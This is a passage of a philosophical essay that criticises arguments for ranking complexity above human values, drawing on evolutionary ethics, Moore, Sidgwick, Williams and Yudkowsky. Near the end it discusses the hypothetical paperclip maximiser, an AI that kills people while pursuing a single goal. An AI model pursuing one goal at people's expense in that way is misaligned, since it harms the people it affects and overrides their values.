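By this standard we are extraordinarily wasteful. Vidal quotes an estimate that, for each person on Earth, the Sun sends about 81 million gigawatts into empty space, roughly four trillion times the 20 kilowatts that an average person in an industrial country used in the 1980s. But sunlight that misses the Earth is wasted only if somebody ought to be using it, and the physics doesn't establish that. Vidal also doubts that the rule gives clear guidance, since people living through a revolution can't tell whether the disorder around them will lead to a better organised society.

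Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible, draws the opposite lesson from the same physics. Its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, argue in a 2022 post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, that thermodynamics favours systems that get better at capturing and using up free energy, that intelligent civilisations are such systems, and that we should go along with this tendency. They want us to join a process that speeds up the growth of disorder, which Freitas wants us to hold back. If the laws of physics guarantee that civilisation will grow, nobody needs to help. If they don't, people who prefer a smaller or slower civilisation are not breaking any law of physics, and the accelerationists have to give them some other reason to change their minds. They could cite the longer and richer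 lives that growth might bring, but that reason doesn't come from thermodynamics.

### Biological functions

Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping noise. Many philosophers explain the difference by the heart's history. We have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the thumping was incidental. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, so there is a sense in which it ought to pump even when it can't. Selection therefore seems to supply an "ought" of its own:

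1. Natural selection gives organisms and their parts functions.
2. A thing ought to perform its function.
3. We therefore ought to do what selection gave us the function of doing.

But a failure to function isn't a moral failure. A man who has a vasectomy stops part of his body from performing its function, and a nun who takes a vow of chastity does the same in a way, but neither has wronged anyone. And if sexual jealousy evolved to drive away rivals, a man who beats up his wife's colleague does wrong even though he may be functioning perfectly.

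This argument also leads to the wrong goal. Selection favours parts that raise fitness, whether they are complex or simple. The eye's function is to see, not to be complex, and a cave fish that loses its eyes in the dark has not violated any duty to complexity.

The English philosopher Philippa Foot gave a more attractive version in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). She argued that we judge living things by the way of life of their species. An oak needs deep roots, and a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective. Likewise, humans need to be able to trust one another, so someone who breaks promises has a defect of character. Foot used "function" to mean what a trait contributes to a creature's life now, whereas evolutionary biologists use it to explain why the trait spread. She also denied that choosing to have no children is a defect, because what is good for humans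 includes more than survival and reproduction.

Foot's theory is more plausible than the argument from selected functions because it is about what makes a human life go well. For the same reason, it can't support giving complexity priority over human wants. If our nature gives us reasons, they are reasons to be trustworthy, have friends and look after our children, even when a different life would add more complexity to the world.

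Smith tries to find a purpose for life as a whole. He begins with Aristotle, who thought that everything has a *telos*, or natural goal, and that it is right for humans to fulfil theirs. People seem to pursue many goals; in Smith's example, Sally goes to work for money and Bill goes to dance class because he loves to move. Aristotle argued that people pursue all these things for the sake of happiness, while nobody pursues happiness in order to get money. Smith looks for a goal of this kind for all living things and arrives at the production of ever greater complexity.

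He knows that some organisms, such as parasites, have become simpler, but replies that a general tendency can have local exceptions, just as living things can build up order without violating the law that disorder increases overall. He also thinks that each major transition made far more diversity possible, and that the arrival of creatures like us, with reason and culture, did so most of all.

The comparison with Aristotle fails because Sally can recognise happiness as her goal. If someone pointed out that her job was making her miserable, she would have a reason to leave it. But bacteria don't aim at complexity, and most people don't either, so complexity would be at most a result that living things have in common. Every living thing also gives off heat, more reliably than it produces complexity, but nobody thinks that warming the surroundings is the purpose of life. Smith could answer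 that complexity is more interesting than heat. It is, but we would have to make that judgement about what is worth having before deciding which result to call the goal.

### The implicit goal of selection

In *Evolutionary Values*, a Principia Cybernetica web page, the systems theorists Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn and Valentin Turchin accept that nobody can derive a primary value from nature, but argue that our values must be consistent with evolution. They argue that natural selection has an implicit value because it keeps some things and eliminates others. That value is survival or, if we include reproduction, fitness. They therefore adopt fitness as their primary value.

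Heylighen and his colleagues take one more step to reach something like complexity. Organisms have to keep improving because their competitors do, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. So anyone who values survival must also value continual progress. They conclude that the ultimate good is for evolution itself to continue, with growing intelligence, organisation and mastery over the universe.

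They illustrate the difference between fitness and happiness with opioids. They would refuse to hand out opioids that made everyone perfectly happy today if this was unsustainable, because it would threaten our long-term survival. Most people would agree, but so would someone who cared only about happiness, since we would lose all the happiness of later years. The example therefore gives us no reason to value survival apart from the lives it makes possible.

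It is also misleading to say that selection values anything. A sieve keeps large stones and lets small ones through, but that doesn't give stones a reason to be large. A value would not last if it led everyone who held it to die out, but this rules out very few values. Survival need not be our main purpose just because we need it to do anything else. Everyone has to eat, but hardly anyone treats eating as their main purpose.

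The inference from survival to progress is also doubtful. An organism can keep up with its competitors by becoming simpler, as the tapeworm's ancestors did. A person who took fitness as her primary value would have to welcome such a change whenever it increased fitness.

*The Beginning and the End* goes further and calls fitness "tautologically a good value" because it implies survival. Vidal measures a system's fitness by dividing the number of agents in the future by the number in the present. High fitness implies that something is likely to last, but not that it is worth keeping. For example, a chain letter has a high fitness of about three if each recipient sends out three copies, but it is still a nuisance.

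Vidal himself concludes that evolutionary values provide a theory of action, not a theory of what is valuable. He describes six choices that evolving systems face, such as whether to compete or cooperate and whether to explore new resources or exploit familiar ones. Studying these choices can teach people how to pursue almost any aim, including a bad one. He also notes that we have to decide whose fitness to promote, since what is good for a body may not be good for a society. For a theory of what is valuable, he turns to developmental values because development has a direction, but this brings back the difficulty of explaining why a direction is good.

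Heylighen returned to the subject in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), which explains values as stand-ins for natural selection. If animals had no sense of taste, selection would act on their diet through deaths from poisoning. An animal that finds poisonous berries bitter spits them out first. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such a mechanism a "vicarious selector". Later selectors work further from the danger. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can see the bush and imagine the consequences avoids it altogether. Heylighen thinks our feelings about beauty and fairness also have roots in old instincts of this kind.

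Heylighen's account explains where values came from, but it does not show that we ought to maximise fitness. It also counts against taking a single goal from evolution. He argues that the selectors work separately, respond to different situations and often conflict, and that no single scale could combine them. For example, a hungry man eats everything on the table, then remembers that he wanted to lose weight. Heylighen thinks such conflicts are useful because each concern keeps the others from going too far. His main question is whether an AI system could be both highly intelligent and devoted to one goal, which he doubts. But if evolution is our guide to values, his account suggests that we should have many of them and be suspicious of anyone who wants to maximise just one.

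We also have no hidden goal of fitness that we have been neglecting. As Yudkowsky points out in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, organisms carry out evolved behaviour without aiming at fitness.

### Belonging to life

The chemist Michael Mautner bases a duty on our kinship with other living things. Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, argues roughly as follows:

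1. All living things act as if their purpose were to survive and multiply.
2. If something behaves in every respect as though it had a purpose, it has that purpose.
3. Humans are living things.
4. Our purpose is therefore to safeguard and propagate life.

He calls the second idea "observational equivalence" and compares it to Turing's test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. As evidence of our kinship with other organisms, he points out that they all use the same genetic machinery, that yeasts share half our genome, and that we feel closer to a cactus than to a rock. He also thinks the complexity of living things gives them a unique place in nature.

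Mautner's conclusions are ambitious. He wants to send microbes to other solar systems, and calculates that the asteroids could support thousands of trillions of people. He measures success by adding up the mass of living things over time:

BIOTA = ∫ *B*(*t*) d*t*

Here *B*(*t*) is the total mass of living matter at time *t*, so the result is in kilogram-years. A five-tonne elephant that lives for sixty years contributes 300 tonne-years, and a 300-tonne mass of algae contributes the same amount in one year. By this formula, we should therefore replace elephants with algae if algae grew more efficiently. Mautner adds that quality of life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life, but these concerns don't follow from the formula, which also gives no weight to the complexity that he thinks makes life special.

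His argument also shifts from organisms propagating their own kind to organisms propagating life in general. A cat behaves as if it wanted to feed itself and its kittens, not as if it wanted to propagate all life. If each organism's purpose is to multiply its own kind, it doesn't follow that any organism's purpose is to multiply all kinds. Many humans also use contraception, stop at two children and spend their money on holidays, so if observable behaviour is the test of purpose, propagation is one of our purposes but hardly the main one.

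Even a purpose we did share with our relatives would not bind us. A girl born into a family of smugglers may have the family's talents and training, but she is free to become a customs officer. Mautner could reply that smuggling is wrong and life is precious. That may be true, but then the reason to propagate life would be that it is precious, not that we are part of it.

Mautner says that "all ethics are subjective" and that science can only provide a rational foundation for them. This makes his position more reasonable and turns it into an appeal to people who already feel a bond with other living things. Many will find this appeal moving. But he can't then tell someone who feels no such bond that she must help fill the galaxy with microbes, or that this matters more than what she does care about.

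### What all reasoning beings would accept

Smith's other argument doesn't require life to have a purpose. He adapts it from Immanuel Kant, who thought that we can never compare our beliefs with the world as it is apart from our minds. On Smith's reading, Kant held that some principles are nevertheless objective in a sense, because every creature that reasons has to accept them. For example, we know that any rational being will find mathematics as compelling as we do.

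Smith thinks something similar holds in ethics. If reason, flexible social behaviour and culture evolve together everywhere, any creature that has ethics will have all three. It will have inherited selfish and social instincts and be able to form general principles. Smith expects it to conclude that creatures like itself matter for their own sake and take precedence over others in a conflict. Everyone capable of having an opinion would share this belief, even though we could not prove it true.

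He supports this with the idea from biology that when unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution, it probably reflects something general about the problem. Fish, for example, may share a body shape because it is the best one for moving through a fluid. This is a good reason to expect intelligent aliens to value their own kind. But being useful in water doesn't make a streamlined body morally better than a square one. If selection everywhere favours social creatures that put their own kind first, it could lead them all to the same prejudice.

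The comparison with mathematics and logic is also weak. Anyone who argues against logic has to use it, but a person can argue against the special importance of reasoning beings without contradicting herself. Smith himself discusses the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that if there is life on Mars, the planet belongs to the Martians, "even if the Martians are only microbes". Smith calls this misguided and suggests in a footnote that Sagan may have been thinking of the microbes' value to us. But other people, including Randolph and McKay, do believe that microbes have value of their own, and these people belong to a species with reason, social life and culture.

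Smith could reply that his claim is about what such creatures would accept if they thought clearly. He would then need an independent reason to believe that clear thinking leads to his conclusion. And even if all reasoning beings agreed with him, they would be agreeing that reasoning beings matter most, which is a reason to put people before a more complex structure.

### Richards's defence of evolutionary ethics

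Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, gives the most direct answer to Hume. He published "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" in 1986 and answered his critics the same year in "Justification Through Biological Faith." There he asks readers to assume that selection acting on families and groups gave humans a real concern for the good of their community. He doesn't try to prove this, only to show that if it is true, facts can justify moral conclusions.

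In his first argument, Richards compares moral reasoning with logic. We infer "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" by following a rule of inference, without needing a further premise that permits the step. He suggests that we also evolved to follow a moral rule, which takes us from "this action would benefit the community" to "I ought to do it". On this view, a woman who sees a child drowning can move straight from that fact to the conclusion that she should try to save him.

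If someone questions the moral rule, Richards offers a more general one. If a thing is fundamentally of a certain kind, we may conclude that it ought to act accordingly. By this rule, we ought to act altruistically because we evolved to be altruistic creatures. He thinks philosophers justify every system of rules, including modern logic, by showing that it fits what we already have good reason to believe, so ethics is in no worse a position than logic.

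Richards is right that arguments need rules as well as premises, and that we can't justify every rule by another. But a rule isn't good just because we evolved to follow it. After a roulette wheel has come up red five times, many people infer that black is due. If evolution built that inference into us, it would still be a mistake. We can check it by counting how often black follows five reds, but Richards gives us no comparable way to check the moral rule.

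His more general rule seems to rely on two senses of "ought", one predictive and one moral. When we say that the kettle ought to have boiled by now, we mean that a normal kettle would have. Altruistic creatures ought to help one another in this predictive sense, but it doesn't follow that they are morally required to.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that selection also gave us murderous impulses, so an appeal to evolution could justify those too. Richards answers that moral acts, unlike immoral ones, are caused by concern for the community and the intention to act on it. This identifies which evolved motives he counts as moral, but it doesn't explain why only those motives have authority. He also accepts that people can act morally on terrible beliefs. His example is an Inca priest who sacrifices a young woman every year for what he believes is the good of the community.

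If Richards's argument succeeded, it would undermine the argument about complexity. It would give authority to concern for other people because that concern evolved, which would refute the premise that evolved values have no authority. The position of his critic Michael Ruse doesn't support the argument about complexity either. According to Richards, Ruse agrees that facts cannot logically justify moral claims and concludes that moral claims have no justification at all.

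### What our descendants will value

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the American economist Robin Hanson makes a forecast that people might mistake for a justification. He argues that selection favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants in the long run. So far humans have done this through a mess of habits and desires that we barely understand. But creatures that can think abstractly would do better, especially in changing conditions, if they knew they wanted descendants and worked out how to get them. Hanson therefore expects that after enough evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will knowingly value having more descendants.

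He doesn't think politics would prevent this. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval. Starting a fashion that spreads isn't enough either. If someone makes the colour purple more popular, but the habits that led her to promote it are dying out, purple will eventually decline too.

Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He thinks it could be avoided only by stopping evolution, or greatly slowing it, under a strong government covering the whole of civilisation. He considers that too risky because such a civilisation might slowly rot. He later added that some other set of values might happen to coincide with maximum reproduction, though perhaps not for long.

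Even if Hanson is right that selection will favour a value, that doesn't make the value correct. A woman may be certain that her grandchildren will vote for a party she despises, but that gives her no reason to vote for it herself. Hanson accepts that people may not care about winning the evolutionary competition and may be content to pursue their current values, as long as they accept that people like them will make up a shrinking share of the future.

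The forecast can still matter to what we do. Hanson imagines someone who helps civilisation by building a bridge but has fewer descendants as a result. He asks whether civilisation gains from such acts if they make similar acts rarer later. That is a fair question for anyone who cares about the future of civilisation, but it matters to them because they already care.

The forecast should also worry anyone who values complexity, because it implies that our descendants will care about having descendants rather than about things like symphonies. People who devote themselves to preserving languages and rare orchids may leave fewer children than people who don't. Nick Bostrom discusses a related danger in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argues that even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, that would not give us strong grounds for expecting the good trend to continue. He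 describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while every kind of being we care about gradually disappears. Someone who takes her goals from the direction of evolution would have no grounds for objecting to such a future.

### The symmetry objection

All these arguments face the same difficulty if they are meant to rank complexity above our other values. If natural selection can give a goal authority, then the love of children, the dislike of pain and the enjoyment of company have it too. They have a stronger claim to it than complexity does, because selection favoured them fairly directly, whereas complex structures spread only where they happened to be useful. If selection cannot give a goal authority, it gives none to complexity, however long evolution has been producing complex things.

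The original argument is inconsistent because it treats an evolutionary origin as a reason to dismiss our wants but also as a reason to respect complexity. A supporter might say that complexity is the overall result of evolution, while our wants are only local side effects. But that is a difference in size and age, and neither is a reason to obey. We have no duty to obey viruses, for example, although they are older than mammals and far more numerous.

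Another argument for giving complexity priority is that only complex beings can value anything, so we depend on complexity whatever we value. This gives nearly everyone a reason to keep some complexity in existence, but only as a means, and a means doesn't normally outrank the end it serves. A pianist needs a piano, but she has no reason to stop playing in order to own more pianos.

The best reply for a supporter of complexity is to stop appealing to selection and ask how well each of our values holds up when we reflect on why we have it. Many people become less sure that their own country matters most when they notice that people in every other country feel the same. Concern for complexity doesn't have this fault, because it favours nobody in particular. It can extend to a manuscript in a dead language or to bacteria on another planet, whose survival can't have helped our ancestors raise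 children. The supporter can conclude that complexity deserves more trust than the values that plainly served our own interests.

This is a respectable case for caring about complexity, and it doesn't depend on evolution. But a value that applies widely may still have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors. The taste for sweetness, for example, extends to cakes that none of them ate. A liking for order and continuity may have helped people find food, maintain their tools and notice when something was wrong, and it could since have extended to manuscripts and bacteria. This explanation is speculative, but so are many evolutionary explanations of the values that complexity is meant to replace. If it would be unfair to dismiss the love of complexity because of a speculative explanation, it is also unfair to dismiss those values for that reason.

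Reflection also supports values other than complexity. After much reflection, people still endorse kindness to strangers, honesty and the relief of pain. The belief that a stranger's suffering matters is at least as impartial as the belief that a deep structure matters. To put complexity first, its supporter would have to show that it holds up better under reflection than each of these values. Someone who has sat with a friend in agony may think about the question for years and remain much surer that the pain was bad than that logical depth is good.

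## What happens when complexity and other values conflict

Someone can be surer that agony is bad than that logical depth is good and still be wrong about which matters more. But even if complexity is objectively good, a supporter of the argument still has to show that this good overrides our subjective values wherever they conflict, as the fourth premise claims.

### Absolute priority and weighing

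Complexity would have absolute priority over happiness if the smallest gain in complexity justified any loss of happiness. The first letter of a word has this kind of priority in alphabetical order. "Azure" comes before "baby", and the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Happiness would likewise matter only when two options produced exactly the same complexity, which would almost never happen. A town that could fund either a dentist or a new variety of orchid would have to choose the orchid, unless dental care would allow people to create something more complex than the orchid.

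The alternative is to weigh the two goods. Let *C* be the complexity an action adds, *H* the happiness it adds, and *w* the number of units of happiness that one unit of complexity is worth. The action does more good than harm if

*wC* + *H* > 0

If the weight *w* on complexity is 2, saving a manuscript that contains 3 units of complexity is worth a loss of 5 units of happiness but not a loss of 10. If complexity had absolute priority over happiness, no finite *w* would be large enough.

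We can't work out *w* just from the claim that complexity is objectively good. A historian may believe that knowledge is good whether or not anyone wants it, even knowledge of how many pebbles there are on Brighton beach, but she would still not miss her sister's wedding to count them. A value also isn't weak just because it depends on someone's feelings. If a woman has a migraine, that is reason enough for her neighbours to turn their music down.

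The original argument gives complexity absolute priority through its second premise. If evolved values have no authority, *H* drops out of the formula and any gain in complexity prevails. But the fact that our dislike of pain evolved does very little to discredit it, so *H* stays in the formula and supporters of complexity have to argue about *w*.

A compromise would let complexity override other values only when the stakes are high enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), W. D. Ross and C. D. Broad held a similar view of moral rules. They thought the prohibitions on killing and lying often outweigh good consequences, but that enough good can outweigh the prohibitions. Someone could similarly say that complexity outweighs people's convenience but doesn't justify torturing them, or that it takes priority only when all life on Earth is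 in danger. This is much more plausible than giving complexity absolute priority, but we can't derive the threshold from any measure of complexity.

Even a very important good need not be something to maximise. Owe and colleagues distinguish theories on which we should maximise what is valuable, theories on which we should increase it without always seeking the maximum, and theories on which we should always act in accordance with it. Most people respond to friendship in the last way. They try to be loyal to their friends, and would think it odd to drop one of them to help six strangers befriend one another. A person could respect complex things in the same way, by refusing to destroy them carelessly, without feeling a duty to fill the galaxy with more.

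### Five ways to share out complexity

Even if complexity did override everything else, we would still have to decide what counts as having more of it. Vidal and Delahaye imagine dividing the universe into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and describe five goals we might have for them, which they call global, additive, egalitarian, elitist and Nashian (after the mathematician John Nash).

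The table applies the five rules to invented scores for logical depth. One group has three identical communities that score 6 each, and the other has three different communities that score 12, 5 and 2.

| Rule | What it maximises | Identical communities (6, 6, 6) | Different communities (12, 5, 2) | Preferred group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | the depth of everything taken together | about 6 | at least about 12 | different |
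| Additive | the sum of the separate depths | 18 | 19 | different |
| Egalitarian | the depth of the least complex component | 6 | 2 | identical |
| Elitist | the depth of the most complex component | 6 | 12 | different |
| Product (Nashian) | the depths multiplied together | 216 | 120 | identical |

The identical communities score low under the global rule because a program that has produced one of them can print two more copies with very little extra computation. The combined score of the different communities depends on how much they have in common. It can't be much below 12, because producing them all includes producing the deepest one, and it could approach 19 if they shared nothing.

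Vidal and Delahaye say that the additive rule emphasises spreading complexity evenly. The rule does reward copying, but it doesn't favour evenness itself, since scores of 18, 0 and 0 have the same sum as 6, 6 and 6. Vidal and Delahaye present the product rule as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist rules. It is a strict compromise, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, so three communities that score 1 each would rank above two that score 100 and one that scores 0.

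The results also depend on where we draw the boundaries between communities. Suppose we treat the second and third communities in each group as one. The identical pair still scores about 6, so that group becomes 6 and 6. If the communities that scored 5 and 2 have nothing in common, they might score 7 together, and their group becomes 12 and 7. The group of different communities now ranks higher under both the egalitarian and product rules, although nobody's life has changed.

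Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between the rules. They think each has arguments in its favour, and rightly point out that people who want to maximise happiness face the same choice, so this is no special weakness of their theory. But the choice is difficult for anyone who thinks complexity overrides everything else. The usual reason for preferring the egalitarian rule is that it is fair to those who have least, and someone who thinks complexity overrides fairness can't use fairness to decide how to count complexity.

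Vidal and Delahaye add that the choice matters less for knowledge than for things like oil. Everyone can read the same article on the internet, but two people can't burn the same barrel of oil. When interests do conflict, they recommend looking for the action that preserves and augments complexity at all levels, from the individual to the family, society and beyond. This is good advice where such an action exists, but it doesn't help us choose between bringing electricity to a city with a dam and saving the valley full of rare plants that the dam would drown.

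The word "different" can also make a group sound better off than it is. Owe and colleagues mention Sahotra Sarkar's point that two rich people are better than one rich person and one poor one, even though the second pair is more diverse. They suggest that, if ants can be happy, two happy ants may likewise be better than one happy ant and one miserable one. The community that scores 2 may add welcome variety or may need help, depending on how its people are living, which the score does not measure.

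### Murderers, geniuses and newborn babies

Vidal and Delahaye consider whether their theory requires us to respect a murderer, who is as complex a structure as anyone else. They answer that he has destroyed complexity and may destroy more if he goes free, but that executing him would destroy his complexity too. They think modern societies generally try to preserve both the murderer and society, which presumably means locking him up. They treat blame separately. If someone jumps in front of a train, the death is bad, but jailing the driver would make no sense.

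This conclusion is humane, but in the reasoning behind it, the victim's terror and her family's grief matter only if they did some lasting damage.

Vidal and Delahaye avoid ranking a genius above an average person by appealing to the social benefits of equal rights. That argument is weakest when nobody else will learn of the choice. Suppose a sailor far from land finds a great composer and a bus driver drowning, and can reach only one. If he tells nobody that he had a choice, saving the composer can't undermine democracy. The theory then seems to require him to save the composer, while many people think he should toss a coin or swim to whoever is nearer.

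The same problem is more awkward with a newborn baby. Learning and experience add to a person's complexity, and the baby has had almost no time for either. Ranking people strictly by complexity therefore puts her below her grandfather, although most grandfathers would want firefighters to save the baby instead of them.

A better defence than equal rights is to count the work of evolution as part of a person's depth. Billions of years of evolution went into both the grandfather and the baby, so seventy years of learning add very little. By the same reasoning, the genius is only slightly deeper than the bus driver. But the same billions of years also went into mice, so a defence that makes all humans nearly equal also places mice uncomfortably close to humans.

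### Copies, corpses and suffering

Vidal and Delahaye's measure applies as much to exact copies of people, fresh corpses, ecosystems full of suffering and civilisations without consciousness as to books and paintings. They do not discuss the first four cases, for which the measure gives some surprising results.

Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a woman, including her memories, and a minute later someone painlessly kills one of the two. Under the global rule, almost no complexity is lost. But most people would call the killing murder. The woman who dies had plans for the evening and didn't want to die, and the survival of her double is no comfort to her.

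A supporter of complexity could use the additive rule, which gives each woman her full value. That rule also doubles the value of a book whenever someone photocopies it, so he would have to explain why copying matters for people but not for books. The obvious explanation is that each copy of the woman has her own life to live. He could instead say that the spare copy is useful insurance, or that the two women will become different and create different things. Both replies are true, but the first values her as a backup and the second as a source of future work.

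A man who died of a heart attack five minutes ago still has almost all the structure of his body and brain, so his logical depth has hardly changed. If structure were all that mattered, his death would not yet be much of a loss, and freezing his body might prevent most of it. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that the corpse will soon decay and can't preserve, augment or promote anything. That explains why the death of a busy inventor matters, but it explains much less about why the death of a retired man who spent his days feeding the ducks does. He lost the mornings he would have spent with the ducks, and no description of his body five minutes after death would include them.

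In the third case, two forests are equally complex and equally likely to last. In one, a parasite causes the deer constant pain without shortening their lives or reducing how many young they have. A theory on which only complexity has value implies that the forests are equally good. If the parasite is an intricate organism found nowhere else, the theory implies that the forest with the suffering deer is better, and that a vet who could wipe out the parasite should leave it alone.

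This resembles an old dispute in environmental ethics. Owe and colleagues report that critics accuse ecocentrism, the view that ecosystems have intrinsic value, of neglecting the good of individuals. The philosopher Tom Regan called it "environmental fascism". Defenders of ecocentrism reply that caring about ecosystems doesn't force us to choose between them and individuals. This reply works for someone who values both, since she can count the deer's pain as a reason against the parasite. It doesn't work for someone who gives complexity absolute priority, because she must favor complexity whenever it conflicts with the good of individuals.

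The last case is a civilisation of machines that have no experiences. They prove theorems, compose symphonies and store everything safely in enormous libraries. No one enjoys the music or the proofs, and no one ever will. On Vidal and Delahaye's theory, such a civilisation could be much better than ours. Whether that is absurd depends on whether anything can be good in a world without consciousness, a question two Cambridge philosophers argued about more than a century ago.

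### Sidgwick and Moore on unseen worlds

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick found that nothing people commonly judge to be good seemed good out of relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". Beauty was his main test. People call landscapes beautiful, but he thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if nobody could ever see it. He suggested that when people call beauty objective, they usually mean that there is a standard valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from any mind. On this reading, a critic who calls a symphony objectively great means that any good listener should judge it great, which does not imply that the score would have value if no one could ever read or hear it.

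Sidgwick knew that people often pursue beauty and knowledge without thinking of who will benefit. A scientist may care more about the progress of knowledge than about whether any particular person ever has it, and her devotion may compete with people's happiness. But he thought that once we see the alternatives clearly, we will agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they contribute to the happiness or the excellence of human life. Later in the book, he supports a similar conclusion by appealing to the reader's own intuition after careful thought and to a broad comparison of the judgements people ordinarily make.

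In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, which is a heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing better, it would be our duty to make the world more beautiful. A reader who agrees must accept that something other than conscious life has value.

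Many readers are drawn to the beautiful world, but the test is hard to carry out fairly. To compare the two worlds we have to picture them, which makes us the spectators that the example rules out. Filth is disgusting only to creatures that can smell it, and without them it is just another arrangement of matter. Moore's example also provides little evidence about complexity itself, because the preference becomes much weaker if we replace the mountains with a warehouse of very deep computer records and the filth with fine sand.

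Moore's example is even less useful to someone who thinks that complexity overrides other values. Moore believed that unseen beauty was objectively good, but in the same passage he says that any actual choice will affect conscious beings, and that some of these effects always deserve to come before mere beauty.

In "The Ideal," the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concedes that Sidgwick was right up to a point, and that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. He names personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things as by far the greatest goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he went further in his *Ethics* of 1912, where he implicitly denies that beauty alone has value and holds that every intrinsic good involves consciousness.

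Moore had good reason to defend his example of the beautiful world, yet after 1903 he claimed at most that unseen beauty had very little value. His change of mind doesn't refute his earlier view, and some people may still find the example convincing. But if unseen beauty has negligible value, it is hard to believe that unseen complexity outweighs the happiness of everyone alive.

### Reasons for people who don't care

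If complexity overrides other values, then even people who are indifferent to it must have a reason to put it first. The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could have such a reason. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by sound reasoning from what she already cares about, including her desires, loyalties, projects and habits of feeling.

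Williams thought that we can want to do something without having a reason to do it. In one of his examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to drink it, since he wouldn't want to if he knew the truth. A person may also have reasons she hasn't noticed, such as a reason to see a doctor about a symptom she has ignored.

In another example, from a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if no amount of information or clear thinking would connect the army with anything Owen cares about, it is false that he has a reason to join, and his family is only trying to pressure him.

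The same would hold for a woman who learns everything about a forgotten manuscript, thinks it over carefully and still doesn't mind whether it burns. We could call her a philistine, but on Williams's view we could not truthfully say that she has a reason to save it, so complexity would have no normative authority over her.

Realists reply that people can fail to care about things they have reason to care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony would feel as bad as on any other day. He still seems to have a reason to choose the ache. If so, at least one reason does not depend on what a person now cares about.

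A follower of Williams might answer that the man does care about pain, and that a little reflection would show him how arbitrary his exception is. But Parfit's example is a serious problem for Williams, and it would be rash to reject objective value because of Williams's argument alone. Moore would have had no trouble with the woman either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that judging a thing good always brings some attitude of will towards it, though he thought it nearly always did.

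However, the example persuades us because of what happens on Tuesday, when the man will be in agony and will want it to stop. When an unread manuscript burns, nobody later finds out how bad the loss was. So the realist may be right that we can have reasons we don't care about, but she has much better evidence for reasons to prevent pain than for reasons to preserve depth. She also has to explain how strong each reason is, because a reason that applies to everyone can still be weak.

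### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worth having. He thinks some values are so important that losing just one could ruin the rest.

Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had found love or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that had all our values except that it placed no value on experience might go on making genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this third mind is possible, because he doesn't fully understand consciousness, but he thinks a universe without a witness "might as well not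 be".

The third mind matters most for complexity because it closely resembles the civilisation of unconscious machines. Its discoveries could be arbitrarily deep. Yudkowsky thinks they would be worthless but does not argue this at length, and someone who sides with the early Moore will disagree with him. He does explain how a single omission could produce such a mind even if everything else went well.

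*Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines its title as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't sum them up. The phrase causes confusion because the thesis is about how long a full description of our values would have to be, and does not imply that complex things are valuable. If anything, it counts against making complexity the only goal, since a single measure is the sort of short rule that, according to the thesis, will leave out most of our values. The entry compares losing part of them to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

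Suppose a very capable agent cared only about maximising logical depth. It would have no reason to make symphonies or rainforests if something else produced depth with fewer resources. It might cover the planet with computers that ran slow calculations for centuries and stored the results. Vidal and Delahaye would no doubt find this as bleak as anyone would, but they could not explain why by appealing to depth alone.

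The paperclip maximiser is Yudkowsky's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He expects it to fill the universe with paperclips, which would not be a complex outcome. But along the way it might build factories and spacecraft more intricate than any of ours. If complexity is good in itself, these would count as achievements, even if the system had killed people to build them.

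Yudkowsky also answers readers who consider human values provincial and want to let the future go its own way. He points out that the wish for a strange and wonderful future is a human value too. Anyone who wants to improve on our values needs a standard of improvement, and that standard exists in human brains along with the values being judged. So a person who sets aside love and happiness for the sake of complexity is still acting on human values, but has kept only one of them.

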